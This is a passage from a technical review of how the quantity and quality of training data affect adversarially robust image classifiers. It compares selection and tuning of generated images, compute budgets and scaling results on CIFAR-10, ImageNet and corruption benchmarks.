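The totals for the random images and for the million images at 100 epochs are sums of separately measured parts. All the totals leave out about 55 minutes for training the ordinary classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels.

Selecting a fifth of the million images and training for 100 epochs instead of 400 cut the total time from 61.0 hours to 19.1. The shorter training saved 43 hours, and selection added one. Training on all the images for 100 epochs took an hour less than the run with selection, but accuracy was 1.7 points lower under PGD and 1.3 points lower under AutoAttack.

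Selection is still worth doing, since it took an hour and added 1.3 points. Training on the full million images for another 300 epochs added 2.5 points under AutoAttack but took 43 hours. Starting from 200,000 random images, generating 800,000 more added 1.7 points and took about three hours. Tuning the generator added 3.2 points in 26 minutes, the largest gain per hour of the four. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

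The comparison at 100 epochs also depends on the learning rate. The full set reached its best final accuracy with the gradual schedule, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 48.6% at epoch 100, probably because the learning rate was still high. A gradual schedule planned for 100 epochs would be a fairer test, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report one.

Selecting a fifth of the 500,000 real images from Tiny Images barely improved robustness at equal training length. After 100 epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.6% with the full set and 57.8% with the selected fifth. Selection reduced the storage needed, but anyone who already had the images could have saved the same training time by stopping early.

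### How the tuned generator works

Ghosh and colleagues started from a DDPM already trained on CIFAR-10 and added a second term to its usual loss, the error in estimating the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|n - n_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[d_2(\hat{x}) - d_1(\hat{x})\right]$$

Here x_t is an original image with noise n added, t is the noise level and n_θ is the model's estimate of the noise. The image x̂ is x_t after one denoising step. The gap d₂ − d₁ is the same one used to select images, and is measured in an ordinary classifier's latent features. The cluster centres, however, now come from the labelled training images, because no generated set exists yet.

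The first term keeps the images realistic. The second moves the generator toward the boundaries, where the gap is smallest. At high noise levels, x̂ is still mostly noise and the classifier's features probably mean little, so the later, cleaner steps should provide most of the useful guidance.

The weight λ worked best between 0.4 and 0.6, and 10 to 20 epochs of tuning were usually enough. Longer tuning made the images less varied and harder to recognise. As with selection, Ghosh and colleagues used a mixture, taking 40% of the 200,000 images from the tuned generator and 60% from the original one.

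The table leaves out the compute needed to find these settings. Testing one more value of λ takes another training run of about 14 hours, more than thirty times as long as the tuning. The tuned generator therefore takes little compute only for someone who can reuse settings that already work.

### When generation takes most of the time

The DDPM took about 14 milliseconds to generate an image, and one training draw took about 10 milliseconds. The 400-epoch run made 20 draws for every generated image, so generation took only 6% of the total time.

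Generating 100 million images at the same speed would take 16.2 days, while 400 epochs of training take 2.4 days. Most of the images would go unused, because 400 epochs make only 20 million draws. Even 2,000 epochs, the length of Gowal and colleagues' longest runs, would take only about 12 days on this network.

With a larger network, training takes more compute than generation, because the compute per draw grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The WRN-94-16 that reached 73.71% has about ten times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10. Its 500 million draws would take about 600 days on one such card, while generating its 300 million images at the DDPM's speed would take 49 days, or 7% of the total. Even a considerable increase in the time needed to generate each image would therefore change the total little.

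Wang and colleagues got about the same results from a million images generated with ten sampling steps each as from half a million generated with twenty, which took the same total number of steps. At that scale, it therefore makes little difference whether the compute goes to more images or better ones. Below ten steps per image, adding steps helps more than adding images, and steps beyond twenty are wasted.

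### Why the best filter depends on training length

Researchers have studied these choices on a larger scale in ordinary training. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. They compared training on the whole pool with training on only the 10% of pairs whose captions best matched their images.

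After 128 million draws, training on the filtered tenth of the pool scored 7.5 points higher than training on the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million draws, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times. The pattern was the same for other filters. With 32 million draws, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but with 640 million draws the order reversed.

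To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues model the error after n draws as

$$y = a\,n^b + d$$

where b is negative and more useful data have a larger negative b. They assume that the value of a sample falls with repetition:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here k is the number of earlier uses, and τ is the number of uses after which b has halved. If the best pool starts with twice the b of the next-best pool, the two are equal after τ repetitions, and fresh samples from the second pool become the better choice.

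Robust training should show the same kind of reversal, but not necessarily after 35 uses per image. Unlike image classifiers, CLIP compares each image with the other captions in its batch, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the possible comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' adversarial training, thirteen uses per image gave slightly worse results than three. If repeated images become less useful sooner in adversarial training than in CLIP training, strict filters should also lose their advantage sooner.

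Ghosh and colleagues' chosen set is consistent with this. In 100 epochs, the network drew each of the 200,000 images at most 25 times, close to the maximum of 20 for the full million images in 400 epochs. The smaller set therefore shortened training without repeating each image much more often. Training on it for 400 epochs would have used each image up to 100 times.

### Generating hard images as training goes on

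A generator can also adapt to the classifier during training. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to ordinary training on generated images alone. It builds on earlier findings, including those of Sorscher and colleagues (2022), that removing uninformative examples makes training more effective. Generating a large pool and discarding most of it wastes sampling time, so the method tries to generate the informative images directly.

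For ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, training begins with 130,000 generated images. When accuracy on a set of real validation images stops improving, the program generates new images that the current classifier finds difficult, adds them and continues. To make these images, it changes the diffusion model's noise estimate at each sampling step:

$$\tilde{n} = n_\theta(x_t, y) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} H\left(f(\hat{x}_0)\right)$$

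Here x̂₀ is a quick estimate of the finished image, f(x̂₀) is the classifier's prediction for it, and H is the entropy of that prediction, which is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The weight ω sets how strongly sampling favours images the classifier is uncertain about. In the compute formula, this method lowers M but raises g, because each guided step also needs a gradient through the classifier.

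Compared with earlier work, the method achieved higher accuracy on ImageNet-100 with 3.4 times fewer generated images and one sixth of the training iterations. On the full ImageNet, it was also more accurate, with eight times fewer images and 30% fewer iterations. It used as little as one fifth of the compute required to generate a large pool of images and prune it.

In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead choose which real images to imitate before generating anything. They train a classifier for a few epochs, group its outputs within each class into two clusters and take the cluster with the higher loss. They then add noise to each image in that cluster and use a text-to-image model to remove it, which produces a similar image with different details.

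In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, generating imitations of only about 30% of the training images gave a lower test error than imitating all of them. In one comparison that also used a standard data augmentation method, the error was 3.81% with imitations of the targeted images and 4.20% with imitations of the whole training set.

Their generator took 12 hours on four graphics cards to make one new image for each of the 50,000 originals, or about 3.5 seconds of card time per image. The DDPM in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment was about 250 times as fast, though on a different card. With a generator as slow as theirs, choosing before generating is clearly better than choosing afterwards, and it cut the generation time from 12 hours to 3.6.

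Nguyen and colleagues also found that a lower FID doesn't always lead to a lower test error. Without generated images, the error was 5.07%. Adding images made by denoising lightly noised originals, which had an FID of 5.36, reduced it to 4.94%. Using more noise raised the FID to 10.67 but lowered the error to 4.56%. Still more noise raised the FID to 47.35 and the error to 4.99%. The images with the lowest FID were too close to the originals to add much. This is consistent with the results on sampling steps, where a low FID came from more accurate sampling rather than near-copying.

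### Filtering during training

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, filter generated images while an ordinary classifier trains on them. Their method, FROST, estimates whether each image would help on real data. It computes the gradient of the loss for the generated image and compares it with a running average of gradients from real training images:

$$u_i = \hat{R}^\top g_i$$

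Here g_i is the generated image's gradient and R̂ is the average gradient of real images. A positive score means a small training step on the generated image should reduce the loss on real images. To save computation, FROST uses only the gradient of the network's last layer. It keeps a whole batch if the average score is near or moderately above its recent level, and otherwise removes images with unusual scores.

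On CIFAR-100, FROST dropped about a quarter of the images from each of three generators. Accuracy was 0.58 to 1.14 points higher than with all the images, and 0.36 to 1.26 points higher than after dropping the same share at random. In a short test, training on batches with very high scores improved accuracy quickly at first, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.20%, compared with 59.94% for batches with moderate scores.

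FROST saves no generation time, because the whole pool has to be generated first. It also scores images at every draw, so the computation it adds grows with D rather than M. It improved accuracy but reduced training speed by about 6.8%.

Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, tried to decide how many generated images are enough. Their score favours candidates that are close to the boundary, uncertain and realistic, in regions with few real examples. If a region has importance r, c real examples and t generated ones, they estimate the value of adding another as

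$$\Delta = \frac{r}{(c+t)(c+t+1)}$$

This value falls with each image added, and selection stops when the best remaining candidate has a value below a threshold. The rule suits a compute budget because the threshold could be set according to how much compute another image requires. As designed, however, it runs after generation, so it doesn't reduce sampling.

The evidence for LiBaGS is also thin. With 25 real images per class, an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier reached 81.59% accuracy when LiBaGS chose the added images, 81.20% when they were chosen at random and 80.40% when none were added. Results varied by about 1.7 points between repetitions, more than any of these differences. The method also compares every candidate with every other, which is easy for the 100 candidates in this test but would take a trillion comparisons for a million candidates.

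### What would have to hold under attack

These methods would carry over to adversarial training only if their scores predicted how useful an image is after an attack. An image can have a low loss in its original form and a high one after a small change, so FROST would have to attack each image before comparing gradients. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, the attack takes 21 of the 27 forward passes in a training step, so rejecting an image at that point would save little compute.

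In robust training, hard images would also have to keep their correct labels under every perturbation within the allowed limit. Neither Askari-Hemmat and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues need this, because they never attack their classifiers. Lee and colleagues found that the hardest original CIFAR-10 images lowered robust accuracy, and guiding generation toward maximum uncertainty could produce many more such images. A version of this guidance for robust training would probably have to limit how close images can come to the decision boundary, or weaken the training attack for the closest images.

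Deliberate Practice would also need a different signal for when to add images. It adds them when clean validation accuracy levels off, but in adversarial training robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy still improves. Measuring robust accuracy instead would require attacking the validation set regularly. Ghosh and colleagues' tuned generator shows that targeted generation can work under attack, but they tested it with no more than 200,000 images and did not update it during training.

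### A small budget and a large one

Suppose someone has 20 hours on one A100, a WRN-28-10 and a pretrained DDPM, and can reuse Ghosh and colleagues' settings. The best measured plan is to spend about an hour on the labelling classifier, 26 minutes on tuning, 46 minutes on generating 200,000 images and 14.5 hours on training. The remaining three hours or so are enough to generate another 800,000 ordinary images. Adding that many helped when all the images were random, but nobody has tested adding them to the tuned set.

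If good generated images are available to download, as Wang and colleagues' EDM images are, the budget doesn't need to cover generation. Almost all of it can go to training, with perhaps an hour for selecting from a million images.

For a large budget, take 100 days on the same card and a network with 79 million parameters, the size that Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws favoured over a much larger one. The table applies their three-term formula under four assumptions:

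- Training time per draw grows in proportion to the number of parameters.
- A twenty-step EDM image takes as long to generate as one of Ghosh and colleagues' DDPM images, and a ten-step image takes half as long.
- Scoring takes 3.5 milliseconds per image, as it did for a million images.
- Using an image three times is as good as using three different images, which was nearly true in Wang and colleagues' long runs.

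The last column gives the predicted change in accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with the first plan. It doesn't include any benefit from selection.

| Plan | Images kept | Draws | Days generating and scoring | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, keep all, use three times | 106 million | 317 million | 17 | – |
| 20 steps, keep all, use once | 235 million | 235 million | 38 | −0.4 points |
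| 10 steps, keep all, use three times | 116 million | 347 million | 9 | −1.0 points |
| 20 steps, drop the worst fifth, use three times | 96 million | 289 million | 25 | −0.1 points |
| 20 steps, keep the best fifth, use three times | 55 million | 166 million | 57 | −1.0 points |

At this scale, the second ten sampling steps are worth running. Omitting them would save about eight days, but using those days for more images and draws would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. A light filter has to add just over 0.1 points to justify its compute. That seems achievable, since Hu and colleagues gained 0.3 or 0.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a filter of this kind. Keeping only the best fifth would have to add a full point, and no one has shown that it does with sets this large.

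This plan depends most on the speed of the generator. If each image took ten times as long to generate, generation would use 67 of the 100 days and leave time for only 124 million training draws. Using each image eight times instead of three would raise the number of draws to 215 million. The transformers trained on Wang and colleagues' images were still improving at about eight uses per image, but that might be too many for a WideResNet.

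## Do the findings hold for adversarial training on ImageNet?

Nearly all measurements of the tradeoff between data quantity and quality come from CIFAR-10. Few researchers have run similar experiments on ImageNet because training on it takes far more compute. The existing experiments all show that more images make ImageNet classifiers more robust, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of image quality. Robust accuracy in this section means accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 unless otherwise stated.

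### What is different about ImageNet

Networks usually receive ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, so each image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. There are about 1,280 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The usual perturbation limit, ε, is half as large, which makes the task easier. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d, where d is the number of values per image. Halving ε divides that number by four, and the larger images multiply it by seven, so ImageNet needs about 1.75 times as many examples as CIFAR-10. The model is too simple to take this figure literally, but it gives no reason to think ImageNet is already large enough for robust training.

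To save computation, researchers usually attack ImageNet images with three steps of PGD during training instead of ten. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three steps for this reason, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses networks trained this way. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that this reduces the computation for a TRADES training step from 27 forward passes to 13. Even so, a 100-epoch run took Huang and colleagues about 33 hours on four H100 GPUs.

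Outside data are also harder to exclude, because many models that generate larger images are text-to-image models trained on huge web collections. In ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, however, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2024) found that adding images from text-to-image models reduces the loss more slowly than adding real photographs.

Comparing robust accuracy between papers is risky because a difference of four points may have nothing to do with data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme have a large effect on robustness. For example, two published ViT-B/16 networks, both trained for about 300 epochs on ImageNet without extra images, have robust accuracies of 49.7% and 53.5%.

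### Four million generated images

Huang and colleagues ran the closest ImageNet counterpart to the CIFAR-10 experiments. They generated four million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion model, and trained two networks with and without them. Both networks started from the weights of DINOv3, a model that had learned general visual features from unlabelled photographs, and were trained adversarially for 100 epochs. The table gives averages over three runs. Its last column shows accuracy under an attack not used in training, an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2.

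| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

The generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.94 points for the ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and by 3.26 points for the transformer. Repeated runs varied by less than half a point, and each comparison used the same architecture and starting weights, so the gains are almost certainly due to the images.

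The gains are also about as large as one would expect from CIFAR-10. Four million images is about three for each original ImageNet image, and the same ratio on CIFAR-10 would be 150,000 images. A WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 gained 4.5 points from 100,000 generated images and 5.5 from 200,000. The comparison is only rough, because the perturbation limits, networks and starting weights differ.

The benefit did not always carry over to the ℓ2 attack. The ConvNeXt gained 3.5 points against it, but the transformer lost 2.5.

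The DINOv3 weights seem to have mattered more than the generated images. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch reached 48.06%, 6.82 points below the network with both DINOv3 weights and generated images. If the network trained from scratch also used the generated images, as the comparison implies, the pretrained weights improved the result about twice as much as the four million generated images did. Pretraining is another way of using more data, so counting only the images in the adversarial stage can greatly understate how much data a classifier depends on.

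As on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This raised the ConvNeXt from 54.34% to 56.42% and the transformer from 54.88% to 55.53% without adding images. Matching features helped the ConvNeXt nearly as much with generated images (2.08 points) as without them (2.37), so it had not already learned most of what it could from the diffusion model by training on the images.

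Huang and colleagues found that generated images help on ImageNet, but they tested only one set of them, so their results don't show how the benefit changes with the number of images or with FID.

### A billion images from the web

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real images instead, and far more of them. Its method, AdvXL, trains a vision transformer in two stages. The first stage is long and uses images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels or less, usually with a one-step attack. The second is short and uses full-size images with a three-step attack.

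Shrinking the images saves so much computation because a transformer's workload depends on the number of patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a full-size image has 196 patches and a 112-pixel image has 49. In tests with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, shrinking the images cut total computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches saved as much computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

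Web images come with captions instead of class labels. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore trained the network as one trains CLIP, but with attacked images. A fixed, pretrained language network turns caption i into a list of numbers t_i, and the image network turns the attacked image into a similar list v_i. For a batch of n pairs, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{t_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

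where τ is a number learned during training. The loss is low when each image and its own caption match better than any other pairing in the batch, and the attacker changes the image to spoil this match. Every image is thus part of adversarial training, unlike in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares networks that were never adversarially trained.

The training sets were ImageNet itself, ImageNet-21K (about 13 million labelled images in some 19,000 classes), LAION-400M (400 million image-caption pairs) and DataComp-1B (about 1.3 billion pairs). The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD, and its compute column is relative to the first row. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size.

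| Network | Training images | Draws in first stage | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
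| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only one pair of rows differs only in the training images. With the ViT-L and 256 million draws, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21K increased the number of unique images tenfold and raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Each image appeared about 20 times in the first stage instead of 200. Tripling the draws from the larger set added another 2.2 points. Wang, Li and colleagues had found in early tests that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains. As on CIFAR-10, new images seem to help partly by making longer training worthwhile.

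A larger network also helped more when there was more data. On ImageNet alone, the ViT-H was 0.2 points more robust than the ViT-L, despite using more than three times as much computation. On ImageNet-21K, with 789 million draws, its advantage was 2.2 points. The ViT-H trained on smaller images and against a two-step attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it fits the CIFAR-10 scaling law, in which the best network size and number of images grow together.

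For the ViT-H, going from ImageNet to DataComp-1B raised robust accuracy by 13.3 points. The architecture was the same, so the gain came mainly from the new images and the twentyfold increase in draws. We can't tell how much each contributed, because nobody trained a ViT-H on ImageNet alone for 5.12 billion draws, which would repeat each image about 4,000 times.

The architecture also affects how much a network gains from web data. A ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet was 1.7 points more robust than a ViT-B. With LAION-400M and the next model size up, the ViT was 3.7 points more robust.

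### Did better curation help?

DataComp-1B is more carefully selected than LAION-400M. Its makers filtered a pool of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs and kept about a tenth. LAION-400M also went through automatic filters, but Wang, Li and colleagues describe it as relatively uncurated. The network trained on DataComp-1B was 6.0 points more robust than the one trained on LAION-400M.

That difference can't be attributed to curation, because the DataComp network was larger and trained on about three times as many unique images, with twice as many draws. The comparison between ImageNet-21K and LAION-400M doesn't isolate curation either, because the number of images, the length of training and the kind of labels all change together. None of the AdvXL runs separates curation from size. A direct test would be to train the same ViT-L on 400 million pairs from each web collection, with 2.56 billion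 draws in both runs.

### More computation without more data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far computation alone can improve robustness. They considered ImageNet impractical for so many runs and trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million generated images. They sorted the runs by computation, took the most robust one at each level, and fitted

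$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

for AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. The exponent is rounded, so the true gain could be half as large or half as large again. Accuracy improved faster with computation when the training set included generated images. Network size also mattered more with these images, while the choice of loss mattered less.

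The AdvXL results show a similar contrast on ImageNet. With ImageNet as the only training set, going from the ViT-B to the ViT-H raised computation elevenfold and PGD accuracy from 52.5% to 54.9%, an exponent of about 0.02. Moving the ViT-H to DataComp-1B raised computation about sevenfold and accuracy from 54.9% to 68.2%, an exponent of about 0.11. Each estimate rests on just two runs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that extra computation improves robustness on ImageNet much more when it comes with new images.

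Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to repeat a CIFAR-10 run by Gowal and colleagues, using the same network and the same million generated images. They reached 59.92% instead of 63.58%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. On ImageNet, a 3.66-point gap would exceed the 3.26 points that generated images added to Huang and colleagues' transformer.

### Two results above 71%

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their two largest networks on DataComp-1B, then briefly trained them further on 336×336-pixel images. On 5,000 ImageNet test images, the ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy and the ViT-g, which has about a billion parameters, reached 71.0%. The best earlier network, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone, had reached 59.6%.

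Data can't explain all of that 11.4-point improvement. The ViT-g is about five times as large as the Swin-L and used twelve times as much training computation. Image size may matter too, since an earlier ConvNeXt-L rose from 57.7% to 59.4% just from being tested on larger images. But going from the ViT-H to the ViT-g, with the same data and number of draws, added only 1.2 points. Given the 13.3-point PGD gain for the ViT-H, most of the improvement probably came from the web images and the longer training they allowed.

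The web-trained networks also resisted types of attack not used in their training. The ViT-g reached 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, it reached 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet with generated images. The researchers credit the result to using both more generated data and a larger network. They found that the loss oscillated during training and that this led to overfitting, so they changed the training strategy to reduce it. Generated images therefore did not remove the risk of overfitting at this scale, although half a million of them had done so for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

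This score is 0.54 points above the ViT-g's, a difference of 27 images in a test of 5,000. It does not show that generated images are as good as a billion web photographs, because the abstract of Wu, Huang and colleagues' paper omits the perturbation limit, architecture, number of generated images and pretraining, and gives no separate figures for the effects of data and network size. If the generator or the starting weights were trained on web photographs, both results would depend on web data. The best measurement of what generated images add on ImageNet is therefore still the gain of three to five points in Huang and colleagues' matched runs.

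## Does the answer change for image corruptions and changes of image source?

Images also change without an attacker's involvement. Cameras add noise, fog hides detail, and a classifier trained on photographs may have to recognise a drawing. Researchers use standard datasets to test how classifiers handle these changes. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries and other artistic renderings of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure.

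Unlike the images that PGD and AutoAttack produce, corrupted images and images from a new source aren't designed to fool the particular network under test. Scores on them are averages over ordinary damage, and a network without adversarial training can score well yet misclassify nearly every image under PGD. The scores therefore don't establish robustness to adversarial attacks, but they can show whether more or better training images help against other kinds of change.

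### Thirty-six networks and six kinds of change

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers a very wide range of dataset sizes. Zimmerli and colleagues took 36 published networks, trained on anywhere from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and tested each on six families of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
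- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the image
- semi-transparent patterns of nested polygons
- moving the main object to a black or noisy background
- the damage in ImageNet-C
- the artistic renderings in ImageNet-R

They measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R they estimated it from the drop in accuracy, which in their checks came out about three points too low on average. They then averaged the six families with equal weight and fitted a line:

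$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

A tenfold increase in training images is thus associated with an ASR about three points lower. DINOv2 is a family of four networks trained without labels on 142 million curated images. The fit predicts an ASR of 29.8% for that many images, but the largest DINOv2 network has an ASR of only 10.3%, which is better than the 15.6% of the best network trained on 22 billion images. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that curation can matter more than volume.

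### Was it the curation?

All four DINOv2 networks trained on the same curated images, so curation can't explain the differences among them. The smallest does slightly worse than the fit predicts. Larger networks in the sample also tend to have larger training sets, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sizes, so a fit on dataset size alone credits images with some of the benefit of larger networks. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both sizes together:

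$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The table applies both fits to DINOv2.

| Network | Parameters | Measured ASR | Predicted from images | Predicted from images and parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 23 million | 32.6% | 29.8% | 41.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 87 million | 22.1% | 29.8% | 34.5% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 million | 12.6% | 29.8% | 27.6% |
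| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 10.3% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

Network size accounts for about half of the largest DINOv2 network's apparent advantage. All four DINOv2 networks still score 9 to 15 points higher than the second fit predicts, and curation may be part of the reason. But DINOv2 also has its own training objective, and its three smaller networks learned by imitating the largest one (distillation).

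Other networks in the sample show how much the training method can matter. Three transformers with 86 to 88 million parameters were trained on the same 14 million ImageNet images. The one trained on labels alone has an ASR of 37.2%, compared with 28.6% for BEiT, which first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and 20.1% for its successor, BEiTv2. BEiTv2 therefore does slightly better than DINOv2-B with a tenth as many images and without DINOv2's curation. However, that count leaves out the much larger web collection used to train a CLIP model that BEiTv2 also learned from. The comparison shows that a gap of this size can arise without any benefit from curation, though it doesn't rule out such a benefit.

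The second fit probably understates the benefit of more images. Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP networks of one design trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion pairs, with both sets selected in a similar way. The larger set lowered the ASR from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This is close to the first fit and far above the 0.46 points in the second. The second fit's estimate may be smaller because many of the largest datasets were used to train CLIP models, which classified ImageNet without training on its labels, while most of the other networks had trained on them.

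The relative effects of network size and dataset size also differ from those in adversarial training. In the second fit, doubling a network's parameters lowers the ASR by 3.8 points, and doubling its training images lowers it by 0.14. In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10, doubling the images helps a large network more than doubling its size does, even at 100 million images. Their estimate is more trustworthy for the setting it covers because they varied each factor deliberately, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues compared finished networks that differ in many ways at once.

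### Different images help with different damage

A single average also hides large differences between the six families. On artistic renderings, the largest DINOv2 network has an ASR of 17.9%, while the best network trained on web images and captions has 4.0%. As dataset size grows, ASR falls much faster on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large web collections already contain drawings and paintings but few images with the noise and blur of ImageNet-C.

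Filtering training data can make a network more robust to one kind of image change and less robust to another. Researchers compared CLIP networks trained on two large web collections, one of which had been filtered for quality by a trained network. The network trained on the filtered collection was fooled less often by changes in hue (10.8% compared with 14.5%) but more often by the heaviest circle pattern (87.7% compared with 77.3%). They suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects. The overall averages were almost equal, at 24.0% and 24.3%.

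Training on corrupted images can improve robustness more than using a larger dataset. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, for three more epochs on ImageNet with polygon patterns over half of the images. On a test with ten easily distinguished classes and a different, more opaque pattern, its accuracy rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. DINOv2-B, which was trained on a larger dataset, scored 86.5%, and six people averaged 93.3% on a small sample of the same task. The improvement carried over to polygons of other shapes but much less well to new colours. Similarly, adversarial training against one kind of attack may not protect against another.

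### Mixing web sources

A controlled test of data sources has to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the number of images. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr photographs, Wikipedia, Reddit and general web pages, with 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs from each. They tested the models on ImageNet and on four collections that differ from it, and deliberately left out adversarial examples and artificially corrupted images.

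They measured *effective robustness*, which compares networks at equal ImageNet accuracy. On a plot of sketch accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, networks trained on images from one source fall close to a line, regardless of training length or number of images. Networks trained on another source fall close to a different line, and those on a higher line lose less accuracy when the test changes from ImageNet to sketches.

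No training source was best on every test. Stock photographs from Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the best effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. For all six sources, the same line related accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

Mixing two sources gave a line between their separate lines. Nguyen and colleagues first combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a large web collection, keeping the total at 15 million. Using all 30 million pairs hardly moved the line, so doubling the number of images did not make up for the weaker source.

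They explain this with a two-class model much like that of Schmidt and colleagues. For a linear classifier trained on n examples with d inputs, accuracy on test i follows

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_i) = \cos(\theta_i, \theta)\,\frac{\rho_i\,\rho}{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The average images in the training source and in the test are θ and θᵢ, and the cosine measures how well they align. The numbers ρ and ρᵢ measure how strong the signal is relative to the noise, and ξ measures the randomness that the training method adds. Dividing the formula for one test by the formula for another gives the slope of the line:

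$$\text{slope} = \frac{\cos(\theta_2, \theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1, \theta)\,\rho_1}$$

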